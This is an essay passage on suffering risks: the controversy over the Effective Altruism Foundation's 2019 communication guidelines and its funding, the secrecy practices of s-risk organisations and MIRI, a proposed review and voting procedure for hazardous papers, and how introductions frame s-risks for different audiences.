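
The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) wrote its draft first, and Vollmer and colleagues say that Beckstead wrote his guidelines in response. This doesn't show who first suggested the idea. EAF staff later described the two documents as the result of working with Beckstead.

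When Torges sent Knutsson the documents, he called them a "coordinated effort". He accepted that EAF would now promote "future pessimism and s-risks to a lesser extent", but expected the discussion to improve because more widely read authors would take EAF's perspective into account. EAF had already commented on important articles by 80,000 Hours and on Ord's forthcoming book about existential risk. Beckstead had invited people to the May event.

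### Knutsson's charges

Knutsson, by then a doctoral student at Stockholm University, did not accuse anyone at EAF of malice. He described Torges as a nice person who believed this was the best way to help those who suffer. He said he did not have conclusive evidence for everything he raised, and that some of it needed more scrutiny.

He first criticized the secrecy around the documents, which both included an instruction to ask permission before sharing them. He had lost access to the July version, and EAF would not give it to him again. He had only the September version, which he thought EAF had revised after his criticism and perhaps softened. He pointed out that EAF claimed to strive for "full transparency" and that Open Philanthropy called openness a core value.

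Many organisations have private rules about what their staff say in public, but EAF sent its guidelines to people it did not employ. Readers of the resulting articles could not have known that the writers might have left out their pessimism to follow the guidelines.

Knutsson also accused EAF of interfering with academic work. In July 2019, after a journal had accepted his paper on the world destruction argument, Torges asked whether Knutsson had considered changing its title or abstract, and offered to help. Knutsson refused, and Torges dropped the matter. Knutsson hadn't found someone else's suggestion of a late change especially problematic, but he objected to Torges's question because EAF had just reached an agreement with Beckstead, who he believed would prefer the paper changed or unpublished.

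In another case, Knutsson told Torges about a philosophy professor's seminar called "Pessimism about the Future". The professor planned to argue that it is not unreasonable to believe extinction would be good overall. Torges then contacted the professor. Knutsson doesn't know what Torges wrote, and says a warning to be careful about extremists would have been fine.

The third case was a question on the Effective Altruism Forum about killing people and replacing them with happier beings. The poster quoted Knutsson's paper. According to Knutsson, Vollmer told him he had spoken to the poster beforehand and might have discouraged the post if it had used a "world destruction" framing.

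None of these approaches seems to have stopped anyone from publishing. But if Knutsson reports Vollmer's remark correctly, EAF was prepared to discourage public discussion of an academic paper because of how somebody described its topic.

Knutsson understood the guidelines to bind people whom EAF employed or funded, although the text only encourages authors to follow them. He also says he "was told essentially" that he could probably get future funding if he followed them. If so, they put more pressure on a doctoral student than their polite wording suggests, because very few organisations fund work on s-risks.

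Knutsson's last charge was that the citations were one-sided. For opposing views on ethics, Vollmer and colleagues suggested Beckstead's dissertation, an essay by the philosopher Theron Pummer and a post by Shulman. For moral uncertainty, they suggested Bostrom, MacAskill and Ord, among others, all three of whom, like Shulman, had endorsed Beckstead's guidelines. Knutsson believed this was part of an older pattern. A syllabus that CEA had compiled for university lecturers listed seven texts on the far future, three of them by CEA's own trustees and none by a philosopher with a pessimistic view, such as David Benatar.

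The syllabus supports his complaint more strongly than the guidelines do. A suffering-focused author who wants to cite opponents will naturally turn to people like Beckstead. The guidelines also recommended texts on cooperation by Brian Tomasik and Caspar Oesterheld, who both worked on reducing suffering, and Beckstead recommended four texts on s-risks in return. But he only asked his readers to familiarise themselves with those texts, whereas EAF encouraged its readers to cite the works it listed.

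### The grant

Open Philanthropy's page announcing the grant, *Effective Altruism Foundation*, names Beckstead as one of two grant investigators. The funder writes there that it had felt ambivalent about EAF because suffering-focused work of this speculative kind "needs to be communicated about carefully" and could otherwise be counterproductive. It says a major purpose of the grant was to encourage EAF and the funder's other grantees in the field to emphasise objectives that people with different values share.

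The person who wrote one set of guidelines helped assess Open Philanthropy's grant to the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), which had written the other set, and Open Philanthropy openly wanted to influence how EAF approached the subject. EAF had reason to care what Open Philanthropy thought, since the grant was worth about $500,000 a year, roughly half of EAF's 2020 budget, although some of the money was for EAF to give to others. In December 2019, EAF wrote that it expected the guidelines to increase major funders' interest in s-risks, and gave Open Philanthropy's grant as an example.

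Knutsson goes further and asks whether the grant served partly to silence pessimistic views on ethics. After a conversation with an EAF manager, he concluded that Open Philanthropy might not have made the grant without EAF's guidelines. This is plausible, since a funder that was ambivalent because of careless communication would be more willing to give money once the communication improved. But the guidelines could have influenced the decision without being a condition of the grant.

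Knutsson (2019) published an email exchange in which he asked Open Philanthropy whether the grant was explicitly or implicitly conditional on the guidelines. He also asked whether Beckstead had influenced EAF's text and, if so, whether he had done so as part of his job. Knutsson says a communications officer replied that the organisation had nothing to add to the grant page.

He then asked whether Open Philanthropy had ever made a grant on the undisclosed condition that the recipient would not publicly endorse the idea that the future will be bad overall, or had privately encouraged a recipient not to endorse it. He got the same answer.

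Knutsson (2019) asked Torges similar questions, including whether Beckstead had wanted EAF to recommend his dissertation. Torges first replied that he could not share further information, and then that EAF was not interested in engaging with Knutsson on the issue. Knutsson summarised the replies from both organisations because neither had told him whether he could publish them.

These refusals are weak evidence of a secret condition. An organisation hiding one would have reason not to answer, but so would one that didn't want to argue with a critic who had just accused it of suppressing ideas. Still, Open Philanthropy would have lost little by flatly denying that a condition existed, which would have removed the most damaging suspicion.

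Even a conditional grant might not have been improper. If a climate foundation funded a charity on condition that it stop telling teenagers they are certain to die in a disaster, few people would object as long as the foundation announced the condition. More would object if the foundation kept it secret and the charity then asked university scientists to change the titles of their papers. The case against EAF and Open Philanthropy therefore depends more on how private the arrangement was and how many outsiders it affected than on whether there was a condition.

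### Fear of violence and other motives

Knutsson assumed that the official justification for the guidelines would be that pessimistic writing might lead an extremist to kill people. He did not believe this was the only reason, partly because several of those involved had promoted utilitarian ideas, which can also justify killing. He thought they were probably more worried specifically about killing that would prevent a vast and happy future. He also suggested that Beckstead, who had argued that the expected value of the future is astronomically great, might have exaggerated the danger so that EAF would help suppress a competing view.

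EAF had never claimed that violence was its only concern. Vollmer and colleagues say that people with the NNT beliefs might obstruct other effective altruists, directly or indirectly, which would be uncooperative. They also say the guidelines would protect EAF's reputation, and they expected access to large donors, advice from senior researchers and regular joint retreats with leading researchers on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend). Knutsson is therefore right that there were other motives, but anyone who received a copy of the guidelines could read about most of them there.

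He has no direct evidence that Beckstead wanted to suppress a rival view. Beckstead asked his own side to admit that the future might be terrible and that their optimism rests on disputed assumptions, which would be a strange request if he wanted to spread optimism. But he did not ask critics of negative utilitarianism to stop telling readers that it would support destroying the world, an obvious request if his only goal was to keep readers from contemplating extinction. Beckstead may not have thought of it.

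The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) defended the guidelines in its plans for 2020. It considered itself responsible for ensuring that people who came to prioritise s-risks through its writing also shared its cooperative approach and its commitment against violence, and it expected the guidelines to make this more likely. Its view of its responsibility is reasonable, but EAF had no data on whether the guidelines would have this effect. Measuring the effect would be very hard because violence of this kind was too rare for anyone to detect a decline.

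EAF also argued that the guidelines would help people who worried about s-risks. It said that until 2018 these people had collaborated little with those who worried about extinction, so EAF's work had received less attention than it could have. Other effective altruists had advised it to do less public moral advocacy and more research on how to reduce s-risks. EAF had followed this advice, partly because it already thought the research more urgent. It expected Beckstead's guidelines to bring in more outside experts and to improve how popular articles presented s-risks.

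There were signs that this was working. On average, participants in the May workshop said that attending was about four times as valuable as what they would have done otherwise. But they had chosen to attend, and EAF might have been able to hold the workshop without the guidelines.

EAF listed not seeking feedback on the guidelines systematically enough among its mistakes of 2019, saying this had left some people in its network dissatisfied. It also said it should have published the full text sooner. It had planned only to mention its efforts in its end-of-year update, but some community members argued that everyone should be able to see the guidelines, and it agreed. Knutsson's essay had already quoted long passages from them, so keeping them private would have achieved little by then.

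Knutsson published his essay without first asking the people he criticised for comment. He gave several reasons, including that he didn't expect honest answers and that he was concerned for his safety. He said he was worried about someone who considers it extremely important that the future contain vast amounts of value and who sees him as an obstacle, though he did not fear that anyone he named would kill him. EAF had the opposite concern, about a reader who wants the future not to happen.

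### Whether the bargain was even

In the comments on the Effective Altruism Foundation post, one reader said that EAF's guidelines had at first seemed like a one-sided compromise in return for grants. After the reader heard about Beckstead's guidelines, it looked like a good deal, but the doubts then returned. The reader argued that nearly everyone already thinks s-risks would be terrible, including people who value happiness as much as they disvalue suffering. Expecting longtermists to mention s-risks therefore asked little of them, whereas suffering-focused writers were expected to undermine their own views.

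Beckstead did not name negative utilitarianism or any other specific suffering-focused position. The closest he came was asking writers to point out that they assume it is very good for many happy people to exist. That was a concession, but a small one compared with EAF's request to present the best arguments against one's own position.

EAF's representative replied that the two documents were fairly similar, since both recommended mentioning moral uncertainty and the arguments that mattered most to the other side. The representative thought nuanced arguments would win over more people in effective altruism, but was less sure about other audiences. The representative also said community feedback had been largely positive, but this is hard to judge because EAF had just admitted it hadn't sought feedback systematically.

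The reader accepted that the arrangement might be fair anyway, and asked about two kinds of advocacy. The representative said it seemed fine to argue that people should work on something other than preventing extinction, but thought that arguing for voluntary human extinction might inspire riskier content, depending on framing and context. These answers were more permissive than the guidelines, in which Vollmer and colleagues encourage authors to reconsider any text whose central idea makes extinction seem praiseworthy.

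Even an unequal trade can benefit both sides. If EAF cared much more about s-risk research than about promoting its ethics, it may have gained a great deal by giving up something it valued less. The reader similarly suggested that the deal could be a big win for suffering-focused people who wanted practical work on s-risks and a loss for those who wanted to spread suffering-focused views.

Knutsson was closer to the second group. He wrote academic papers about the ethics, and following the guidelines would have meant writing differently in return for benefits that would go mostly to EAF, such as grants, retreats and influence on popular articles. Vollmer and colleagues said they did not presume to speak for everyone who focuses on reducing suffering. But the more they persuaded independent authors to follow the guidelines, the more those authors bore the burden of an arrangement they had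 not negotiated. The arrangement would have been easier to defend if it had covered only EAF's own staff.

The reader also wondered whether two organisations would be better, one working on s-risks and emphasising moral uncertainty and the other promoting suffering-focused ethics. The Center on Long-Term Risk and the Center for Reducing Suffering now divide the work roughly this way, though that doesn't mean the guidelines caused the division.

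### Whether the guidelines still apply

EAF had promised to reassess the guidelines at the end of 2020 and discontinue them if necessary. By then it had become the Center on Long-Term Risk, which said in its *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020* that it had postponed the evaluation by a few months.

The Center on Long-Term Risk reported the result of its 2021 reassessment about a year later, in *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021*. After talking to staff at Open Philanthropy, it had decided to extend its "commitment to the communication guidelines" until at least the end of 2022. The Center said it had not been able to spend as much time on the question as it wanted and planned a more thorough effort in 2022. It published no findings about what the guidelines had achieved.

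The word "commitment" suggests that the guidelines were more than advice, at least for the Center itself, and the fact that it consulted the funder before extending them supports Knutsson's view that they were part of an agreement. On the other hand, the two-year 2019 grant ended in mid-2021, and by the end of that year the Center depended mainly on funding from a different organisation, the Center for Emerging Risk Research. The Center might have hoped for another grant from Open Philanthropy, but it might also have thought the guidelines were worth keeping for their own sake.

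The Center also said it might explain its work more widely through podcasts, forum posts and public talks once it had revisited its communication strategy. It is unclear whether the fuller review took place, or whether the Center renewed its commitment after 2022.

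## Who decides what is published, and the case against secrecy

EAF's 2019 guidelines encouraged authors to share riskier texts privately, but left the decision about each paper to its author. The two main s-risk organisations do not seem to have published a policy for judging whether a new scenario is safe to publish.

### What the s-risk organisations release

In 2019 the Effective Altruism Foundation circulated nine internal articles and working papers among participants in its research workshops. It did not say why it left them unpublished. It may have feared misuse, but it also listed producing too little written research, even for sharing with peers, among its mistakes that year. Some of the nine may have been unfinished.

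Its successor, the Center on Long-Term Risk, still keeps some work private. According to its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), much of its research on when and how to intervene against s-risks without making things worse "remains non-public", though it released a memo summarising part of this work. It also wrote shorter versions of an internal manual on keeping AI systems from making serious mistakes in acausal trade, for collaborators working on the same problem. It described its experiments on what makes a model spiteful as not yet published, which suggests delay rather than secrecy.

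Most of the work the Center on Long-Term Risk reported for the first half of 2026 was public. It listed five publications on the personalities that language models acquire, released a research agenda on safe Pareto improvements, and invited applications for a four-week online course on that subject. Applicants did not need to know the center's earlier research.

The Center on Long-Term Risk pledged to be "as transparent as possible" about its activities in the December 2021 version of its web page *Transparency*. The version updated in October 2026 lists the Center's purposes, funders and budgets but no longer contains the pledge. The omission is weak evidence of a change in practice, since publishing research is still among the Center's stated purposes. The Center does not explain in either version how it decides what to withhold.

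The Center for Reducing Suffering (2025) offers its books and essays for free. Two of its 2025 essays discuss how to reduce suffering when nobody can predict an action's long-term effects, and its *CRS Fundraiser 2025* (2025) mentions a new blog with weekly posts. Openness is easier for this organisation because much of its work concerns ethics, and an essay on ethics contains little that an extorter could use. The organisation also depends entirely on individual donors, who mostly have to judge it by what they can read.

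Both organisations are small. The Center for Reducing Suffering has the equivalent of about five full-time staff, so a standing committee might not be worth the effort. A short policy document would still be worthwhile, and other organisations have written one. The EA Forum's *Information hazard* page lists an "Internal Infohazard Policy" that the AI company Conjecture posted in July 2022. Without such a document, outsiders can't tell whether an organisation withheld a paper because it was dangerous or because nobody had time to finish it.

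### MIRI's closed research

MIRI tried a much stricter form of secrecy because of a different danger, that its ideas might help other people build powerful AI sooner. In MIRI's *2018 Update*, its executive director, Nate Soares, announced that most of its results would stay inside the institute unless somebody explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit.

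Soares illustrated the problem with two pieces of mathematics. Interval arithmetic gives a lower and an upper bound for each result, so that rounding errors can't go unnoticed. It makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, and MIRI would want to spread such an idea as widely as possible. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning. Soares thought it very hard to predict which kind of idea MIRI would find, or what other people might build on it five or ten years later.

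He also believed that privacy helped people think. MIRI's researchers had noticed that they avoided ideas whose possible misuse they had not yet considered. They reported thinking more freely in closed rooms and at retreats, where everyone knew that nothing they said would be shared outside. The policy was meant to let them share an idea with colleagues first and consider its dangers only before releasing it more widely. Jessica Taylor, who had left the year before the announcement, came to blame MIRI's secrecy for much of her distress.

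Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called this the most extreme reaction it had seen to worries about open research. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the secret project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He did not know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the problem or a flaw in the theory. MIRI still kept most of its other research private by default, and it warned that its published work was not representative of the whole.

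By 2024 MIRI expected to prioritise policy and communications over research, and it described candour as a good default. By June 2026 it was publishing daily commentary on AI news, which MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) promoted as a way to start better conversations about the subject. MIRI does not seem to have formally withdrawn the 2018 policy, and it may simply have had less research to keep secret.

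Ambitious research often fails in public too, so the failure doesn't prove that secrecy was a mistake. But nobody outside MIRI can tell whether a critic would have spotted the trouble in 2018, and MIRI itself couldn't say what had gone wrong.

### How a review could work

Suppose Nora, a researcher, has drafted a paper on when AI systems would carry out threats. It contains a general analysis, two proposals for making threats less harmful, and a detailed scenario that she has not seen anywhere else. Her employer wants to check the paper before she publishes it.

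Ideally, the check would have started earlier. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), which works to prevent nuclear and biological catastrophes, advises funders of biology research to judge proposals on scientific merit first, then check only the shortlisted ones for hazards. This saves reviewers from studying projects that nobody will fund, and the check still happens before anyone has done the work. Nora's employer could have discussed her plan at that stage, when she could still have chosen a less sensitive example.

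Three readers are probably enough, since each additional reader also learns the scenario. One should know the s-risk literature well enough to say whether the scenario is new. Another should know enough about extortion or security to judge whether the scenario would help anyone who meant harm. The third should come from outside the organisation and have nothing to gain from the decision. In a field of fewer than 50 people, the reader who knows the literature is quite likely to be Nora's friend or a competitor for the same grants, and should disclose this if so.

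The forum post *We summarized the top info hazard articles* recommends asking first how "potent" the information is, meaning how many people it could affect, how intensely and for how long. If the potency is low, the author can go ahead. If it is high, the author should ask how rare the information is, or how likely people would be to have it anyway. Anything that could contribute to an s-risk is extremely potent by definition, so in this field the decision depends almost entirely on rarity.

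The readers should also ask who needs the paper. Nora's two proposals are useless if the AI companies that could adopt them never see them, but hardly anyone needs the scenario. Delaying a result also does harm, as Soares pointed out, because others have less time to build on it and someone is more likely to waste effort rediscovering it.

Nora could therefore publish the analysis and the proposals without the scenario. She should say that she has left out an example and explain why in general terms. This might make some readers curious, but hiding the omission would mislead them all about her evidence. She could send the complete paper to a few named people who can use it. MIRI wanted to keep the same options open, including release to the public or only to other closed research groups.

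If the readers reject even the shorter version, Nora should get their reasons in writing and be able to appeal to someone who took no part in the decision. A refusal could also lapse after a year unless somebody renews it, because the idea may have appeared elsewhere by then. An outsider who would have benefited from the paper can't appeal, since he doesn't know it exists. The employer could partly make up for this, without revealing anything dangerous, by announcing each year how many texts it reviewed, released, shortened and withheld.

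None of this binds an independent author, who can publish whatever she likes. She will submit to a review only if she expects it to be fair.

### The unilateralist's curse

The readers also need a rule for when they disagree. Suppose a text is harmful and five people each have the power to publish it. They judge it independently, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it safe. The text stays private only if all five judge correctly, so the chance that it is published is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. With ten people the chance of publication is 65%, and with 21, the number of researchers at EAF's workshop in May 2019, it is 89%.

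This is the unilateralist's curse again, though nobody in the example is a fanatic and each person is right nine times out of ten. (Participants in a private workshop do not normally feel free to publish what they receive, so the 89% shows only what could happen if they did.)

Giving everyone a veto creates the opposite problem. Suppose the text is safe and useful, any of the five people can block it, and each has a 0.1 chance of wrongly thinking it harmful. They then block it 41% of the time. Majority voting prevents most errors of both kinds, because at least three people have to be wrong at once.

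| Rule for five people | Chance that a harmful text comes out | Chance that a safe text stays private |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may publish | 41% | 0.001% |
| The majority decides | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Anyone may veto | 0.001% | 41% |

Suppose an organisation reviews 100 texts, of which two are harmful. With vetoes, it will almost certainly stop both, but it will also block about 40 of the 98 safe ones. With majority voting, it will block fewer than one safe text on average and has about a 1.7% chance of releasing a harmful one. Vetoes make sense only if releasing a harmful text would be enormously worse than suppressing dozens of safe ones. That might be true of a new and detailed scenario, but it isn't true of a survey or an essay on ethics.

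The figures for majority voting hold only if the five people make their mistakes independently. If half the time they all follow the same senior colleague, who is also wrong one time in ten, the majority's error rate rises from 0.9% to about 5%. People who work on s-risks read the same papers and often depend on the same funders, so their mistakes probably coincide. They can reduce the problem by writing down their verdicts before they discuss the text, and by including the outside reader.

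An organisation can publish a text later but can't undo its release, so a reader who is unsure should lean towards waiting. Waiting loses this advantage if nobody reconsiders the text, which may happen unless the organisation sets a date for doing so.

### Consulting worried people first

An author without a review committee can still consult other people. The commenter who thought Kat Woods had acted unilaterally by publishing *ASI Already Knows About Torture* in December 2025 recommended first discussing the issue privately and thoroughly with people who were more concerned. If Woods still disagreed, the commenter advised finding out how opinions were distributed and considering whether the unilateralist's curse might apply. The commenter also suggested that Woods take the essay down in the meantime if these steps had not already been taken.

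Woods replied that "a bunch of people" had already been consulted without changing the author's mind, and invited counterarguments. This answers only part of the advice. In the example of the five people, the one who publishes the harmful text was also unconvinced by the other four. That person should hesitate because four informed people disagree, even if their arguments seem weak. Woods did not say how many of the people consulted were against publishing. Opposition from eight out of ten would be a good reason to wait, but an even split would be a much weaker one.

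The commenter's norm takes little effort to follow, and it makes good sense for somebody about to publish a new scenario. It is harder to justify for this essay, which describes no new way to cause suffering and is about how much secrecy the field should have. If critics of secrecy must first talk privately with the people who favour it, those people gain influence over whether anyone hears the criticism. Newcomers may also not know whom to consult. A time limit would help. An author could send a draft to three worried people, give them a month to reply, and then publish with a fair summary of their objections, leaving out anything they asked to keep private.

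### The case against secrecy

Mistakes last longer when few people can see them. Many s-risk scenarios make claims about bargaining, deterrence or the behaviour of AI systems, and specialists in those subjects could correct these claims if they knew about them. Similarly, the ban on discussing Roko's basilisk left outsiders to reconstruct the argument, and they got it wrong. Private readers can find errors too, and EAF's workshop guests in 2019 included people from DeepMind, OpenAI and MIRI. But the hosts chose the guests, and an expert who thinks the whole subject is misguided is unlikely to be invited or to accept.

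Soares also replied that publishing doesn't guarantee useful criticism. Most machine-learning researchers had no use for MIRI's published theories, and he kept meeting people who had read the papers and deeply misunderstood their purpose. He thought it better to wait until the ideas were clear. This is reasonable for half-formed mathematics, but an s-risk scenario in plain English is much easier for a stranger to criticise.

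Secrecy also makes it hard for donors to judge progress, as MIRI admitted when it announced its policy. In the discussion of a fundraising post by MIRI (2025), a reader asked for a list of its recent outputs and budgets. For projects too dangerous to describe, the reader suggested giving the hours spent, the general type of project and whether it was still going. An employee, speaking personally, replied that MIRI did not publish exhaustive lists because it wanted the freedom to try unusual projects without justifying each one, not because it feared speeding up AI. The employee added that donors who wanted to buy a specific product should give MIRI less.

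When the reader asked which projects had succeeded, the employee named MIRI's early theoretical research on agents and its recent book, both of which are public. The employee's example of a good bet that failed was a research push in 2020 and 2021, which had led to "essentially" nothing. These answers may be weak evidence about secrecy, since the employee could not easily mention a successful secret project. They do show the donor's difficulty, because outsiders can check only public successes.

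MIRI still raised money despite its secrecy. In 2020 it received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $1.1 million from other contributors. A large funder can ask for a private briefing, or pay an expert to read the confidential work and report on its quality, but somebody giving $200 can't. An organisation that withholds most of its work therefore tends to depend on a few large donors, who gain more influence over it.

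Secrecy can also hurt newcomers, because a student who doesn't know what the unpublished papers contain may spend a year repeating one of them. MIRI expected its policy to make recruitment harder, since sharing less research would give it fewer chances to find out who worked well with its staff. Courses and fellowships partly solve these problems. The Center on Long-Term Risk had eight summer fellows in 2026, who could presumably learn more than the public. But staff choose the fellows, so people who disagree with the field's assumptions may never see the unpublished work they would need to challenge them with full knowledge.

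Secrecy gives people who know the secrets power over those who don't. A senior researcher can end an argument by hinting at a scenario that she isn't free to describe, and her opponent can't tell whether it is decisive or silly. A reviewer can also call a rival's paper hazardous just because he dislikes it. Journal editors have power too, as defenders of secrecy can fairly point out, but an author can send a rejected paper to another journal, while one who accepts that a paper is too dangerous to publish can't send it anywhere. Requiring written reasons and allowing outside appeals would limit this abuse, but only if the person hearing the appeal is willing to overrule senior colleagues.

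Finally, secrecy distorts public debate. When worried people hold back their examples, the debate leans towards openness, as Woods's commenter warned. This gives cautious people a reason to keep as little secret as possible, because each example they withhold weakens their own side. Secrecy also makes estimates of the danger harder to assess. 80,000 Hours guesses that outcomes worse than extinction are very unlikely, but its readers can't know whether the unpublished scenarios would raise that estimate or are too far-fetched to matter.

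One remedy would be to show the private scenarios to someone who is trusted by both sides and has not taken a position. That person could say publicly whether the scenarios changed their estimate, and by how much. The public would still have to take the reasons on trust, but it would learn more than it does from a hint.

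## How suffering risks are framed for different audiences

An author who decides that a text about s-risks is safe to publish still has to decide how to word it for readers who have never heard of them. Most introductions contain the same basic argument, that the future could contain suffering on a vast scale and that people should try to prevent it. They differ in their opening examples, how likely they make the danger sound, and what the reader is encouraged to do.

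### Alienation, despair and sensationalism

An introduction to s-risks may alienate readers by asking them to accept, within a few minutes, that machines might feel pain, that people might settle other planets, and that events in the distant future matter now. Readers may decide at any of these points that the subject isn't worth their time and stop reading.

Readers reacted differently to the notes for Max Daniel's 2017 talk. One complained online of having to scroll a long way to find out what an s-risk was and losing interest by then, so Daniel added a definition at the top. Another mocked his comparison of s-risks with factory farming, which they considered an efficient way to produce food. A third had seen similar articles before, but said this was the first one that shook them. The factory farming comparison probably put off few people at the talk itself, which Daniel gave at an effective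 altruism conference where most of the food was vegan.

A reader who despairs accepts the argument but sees nothing she can do about it. tcelferact, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, described a similar reaction to posts about human extinction. Titles such as "We're All Gonna Die" were "extremely tough emotionally" and made tcelferact use the forum less. An author who knows only that readers stopped reading can't tell whether they found the text silly or unbearable.

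Sensationalism leaves readers with a vivid scene that they take to be typical or likely. This is hard for an author to notice, because those readers keep reading and may recommend the text to friends. When Baumann announced his book on s-risks, a commenter recommended a one-minute horror comic and said it had made them feel how important the subject is. The same commenter thought that the most probable s-risks are by-products of other activities and would mainly affect digital minds, but that it would be very hard to make an emotionally compelling comic about those. The comic had therefore moved them with a scenario they didn't consider the most likely. Headlines about Roko's basilisk probably misled many more people in the same way.

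### Four introductions compared

Daniel's talk was for effective altruists who were new to the subject. Baumann wrote *Avoiding the Worst* (2022) mainly for effective altruists who already cared about the long-term future, and he describes it as the first book on s-risks. The 80,000 Hours profile (2022) is one of many that the charity has written on problems people could work on. A 2024 video by the YouTube channel Rational Animations is the most popular in style. Liu and Writer (a pseudonym) published its script on LessWrong.

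| | Opening example | Stated likelihood | Moral assumptions | What people can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel | A scene from the television series *Black Mirror* | Not much lower than that of extinction caused by AI | All plausible value systems count suffering as bad | Work on AI safety and policy, promote international cooperation, do research |
| Baumann's book | Dystopian fiction, in the announcement | At least 1 in 1,000 | When someone lives doesn't affect how much they matter | Change values, improve political institutions, make new technology safer, build a movement |
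| 80,000 Hours | A dictatorship that never ends | Very low for outcomes worse than extinction | The stakes are astronomical if animals and digital minds matter | Learn the subject, then do research or recruit others |
| Liu and Writer | The question of whether anything is worse than extinction | "Significant", with no figure | Almost everyone would want to prevent such suffering | Extend concern to more beings, keep malevolent people from power, support peace, cure painful diseases |

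Estimates of the likelihood of suffering risks are hard to reconcile. Daniel compares their likelihood with that of extinction from AI, so a listener who thinks AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction will infer a much higher figure than one who thinks the chance is 0.1%. Baumann's lower limit of 1 in 1,000 comes from Rozas's *Review of the book* (2023), a philosopher's assessment in an academic journal. Much of the disagreement is about definitions. Liu and Writer's viewers hear only that the chance may be significant, so they can't tell whether this covers mostly happy futures or only those worse than extinction.

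Liu and Writer also compare preventing s-risks to wearing a seat belt. They say the chance of dying in a car accident in the next year is about 1 in 10,000, but people wear seat belts because it is easy and it works. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks small probabilities never matter. But the comparison makes preventing s-risks sound easier than it is, because nobody has found a precaution against them that is as simple and well tested as a seat belt.

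The four introductions also differ in how much they expect of a newcomer. Liu and Writer's viewers can feel that they are already helping if they support a charity for animals or for peace. 80,000 Hours thinks people should understand the area well before trying to achieve anything substantial. It also lists s-risks among its "emerging priorities", below core problems such as extreme power concentration. Someone worried about a permanent dictatorship, the opening example in the s-risk profile, could therefore work on it without ever using the term.

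### "Suffering" or a broader term

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page describes the organisation's goal as addressing "worst-case risks from the development and deployment of advanced AI". Its Effective Altruism Forum profile is more specific, describing the goal as preventing "suffering on an unprecedented scale (s-risk)".

The broader term, "worst-case risks", suits AI researchers, who may already worry about catastrophes without seeing themselves as part of a movement against suffering. It also avoids the suspicion that anyone who talks mainly about suffering must be a negative utilitarian. The drawback is that most people who hear the term applied to AI will think of human extinction, which isn't the Center's main concern. They may also assume that the solution is to make AI systems do what people intend. DiGiovanni writes in his guide for the Center that this appears neither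 sufficient nor necessary to prevent s-risks from AI.

Daniel presented s-risks as a kind of existential risk, which let him start from a term his audience already knew and a concern that most of them shared. His title goes further and calls s-risks the worst existential risks, which could suggest to someone who sees only the title that everybody should work on them first. He spent part of the talk rejecting that conclusion. He meant only that s-risks are the worst in scope and severity, which is true by definition, and explained that priorities also depend on how likely s-risks are, how easily people can reduce them and how many are already trying.

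Rozas would change the definition as well as the wording, defining s-risks as possible futures with "substantial amounts of suffering". Under Baumann's definition, a future full of wonderful lives counts as a serious s-risk if enough people feel very mild discomfort for a few minutes, because the total suffering would be astronomical. Rozas's definition would make the subject less strange, since the growth of factory farming would count as an s-risk that has already happened. But it would also cover so many familiar problems that "s-risk" would no longer distinguish the extreme cases the term was invented for.

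### Many moral views or one

Daniel appeals to common ground, as do Liu and Writer. Liu and Writer ask viewers to imagine a universe with many galaxies of happy people and one galaxy of people in extreme suffering. Nearly everyone, including those who want humanity to spread and flourish, would agree that freeing the people in that galaxy would be good. The example is much less gloomy than most because nobody has to choose between suffering and extinction.

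People can agree that something is bad without agreeing that it should be a priority. A viewer can want to free the unhappy galaxy and still think that curing malaria or preventing extinction should come first. Daniel told his audience that his appeal to all value systems could not settle these priorities. In June 2019 he added to his notes that many people think ensuring a flourishing future matters more, and that his own organisation was committed to suffering-focused ethics.

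In *S-risks: An introduction*, Baumann (2017) argues that a person can worry about s-risks and still think a utopia is quite possible. He says he focuses on s-risks because he considers reducing severe suffering morally most urgent. Readers who disagree with his ethics can still use the rest of the argument, and they can see why he gives s-risks more priority than they do.

Authors can overestimate how many readers share their assumptions. According to Rozas, Baumann's book treats both the time at which someone lives and their species as morally arbitrary. Many people would accept this about time but not about species. The argument would be more convincing to them if it began with humans, as 80,000 Hours does with its dictatorship example, and discussed animals later.

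### Ordinary cruelty or science fiction

In his 2017 introduction to s-risks, Baumann starts with agriculture, industry and war, and uses factory farming to argue that technology combined with indifference is enough to cause enormous suffering. In the announcement of his book, he starts instead with *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and *Black Mirror*, then promises to concentrate on s-risks that are "realistic and avoidable".

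Fiction makes an abstract danger easy to picture. In the *Black Mirror* episode that Daniel used, a man puts a digital copy of a woman through months of solitary confinement, which last only seconds for him, to make her run somebody's home. The scene illustrates Daniel's point that severe suffering doesn't require sadism, since the man only wants her to obey. Daniel explained that the scene wasn't an s-risk and almost certainly wouldn't happen in that form. But a reader who already suspects that the subject is science fiction may stop reading at the first example, and one of Daniel's readers objected that generalising from fiction is no use.

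Liu and Writer respond to this suspicion by pointing out that H. G. Wells described nuclear war in a 1914 novel. The example shows that a strange idea can come true, but it is little evidence of how often that happens, because nobody counts the many novels whose predictions failed.

Precedents are better evidence. In an interview on the Sentientism podcast, Baumann asked why it should seem crazy that something like factory farming could happen again on a larger scale. Effective Thesis' *Preventing S-risks*, written for students looking for a thesis topic, concedes that s-risks are speculative, then argues from historical events and present developments. The example of factory farming alienates people who don't think it wrong, so an author who doesn't know her audience could use slavery instead, which 80,000 Hours also lists as a precedent. These cases show that people can cause mass suffering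 while pursuing profit or power, but not that anyone could do so on the scale of an s-risk.

Another way to deal with doubt is to begin with the strongest objection. Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible* opens with a stranger who asks Pascal for $100 and promises him an infinite sum in return. It argues that s-risks are different because they could happen in many independent ways and their causes are familiar. This will probably reassure philosophers, but a reader who has never heard of the problem may come away associating s-risks with a confidence trick.

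### The worst case or a typical one

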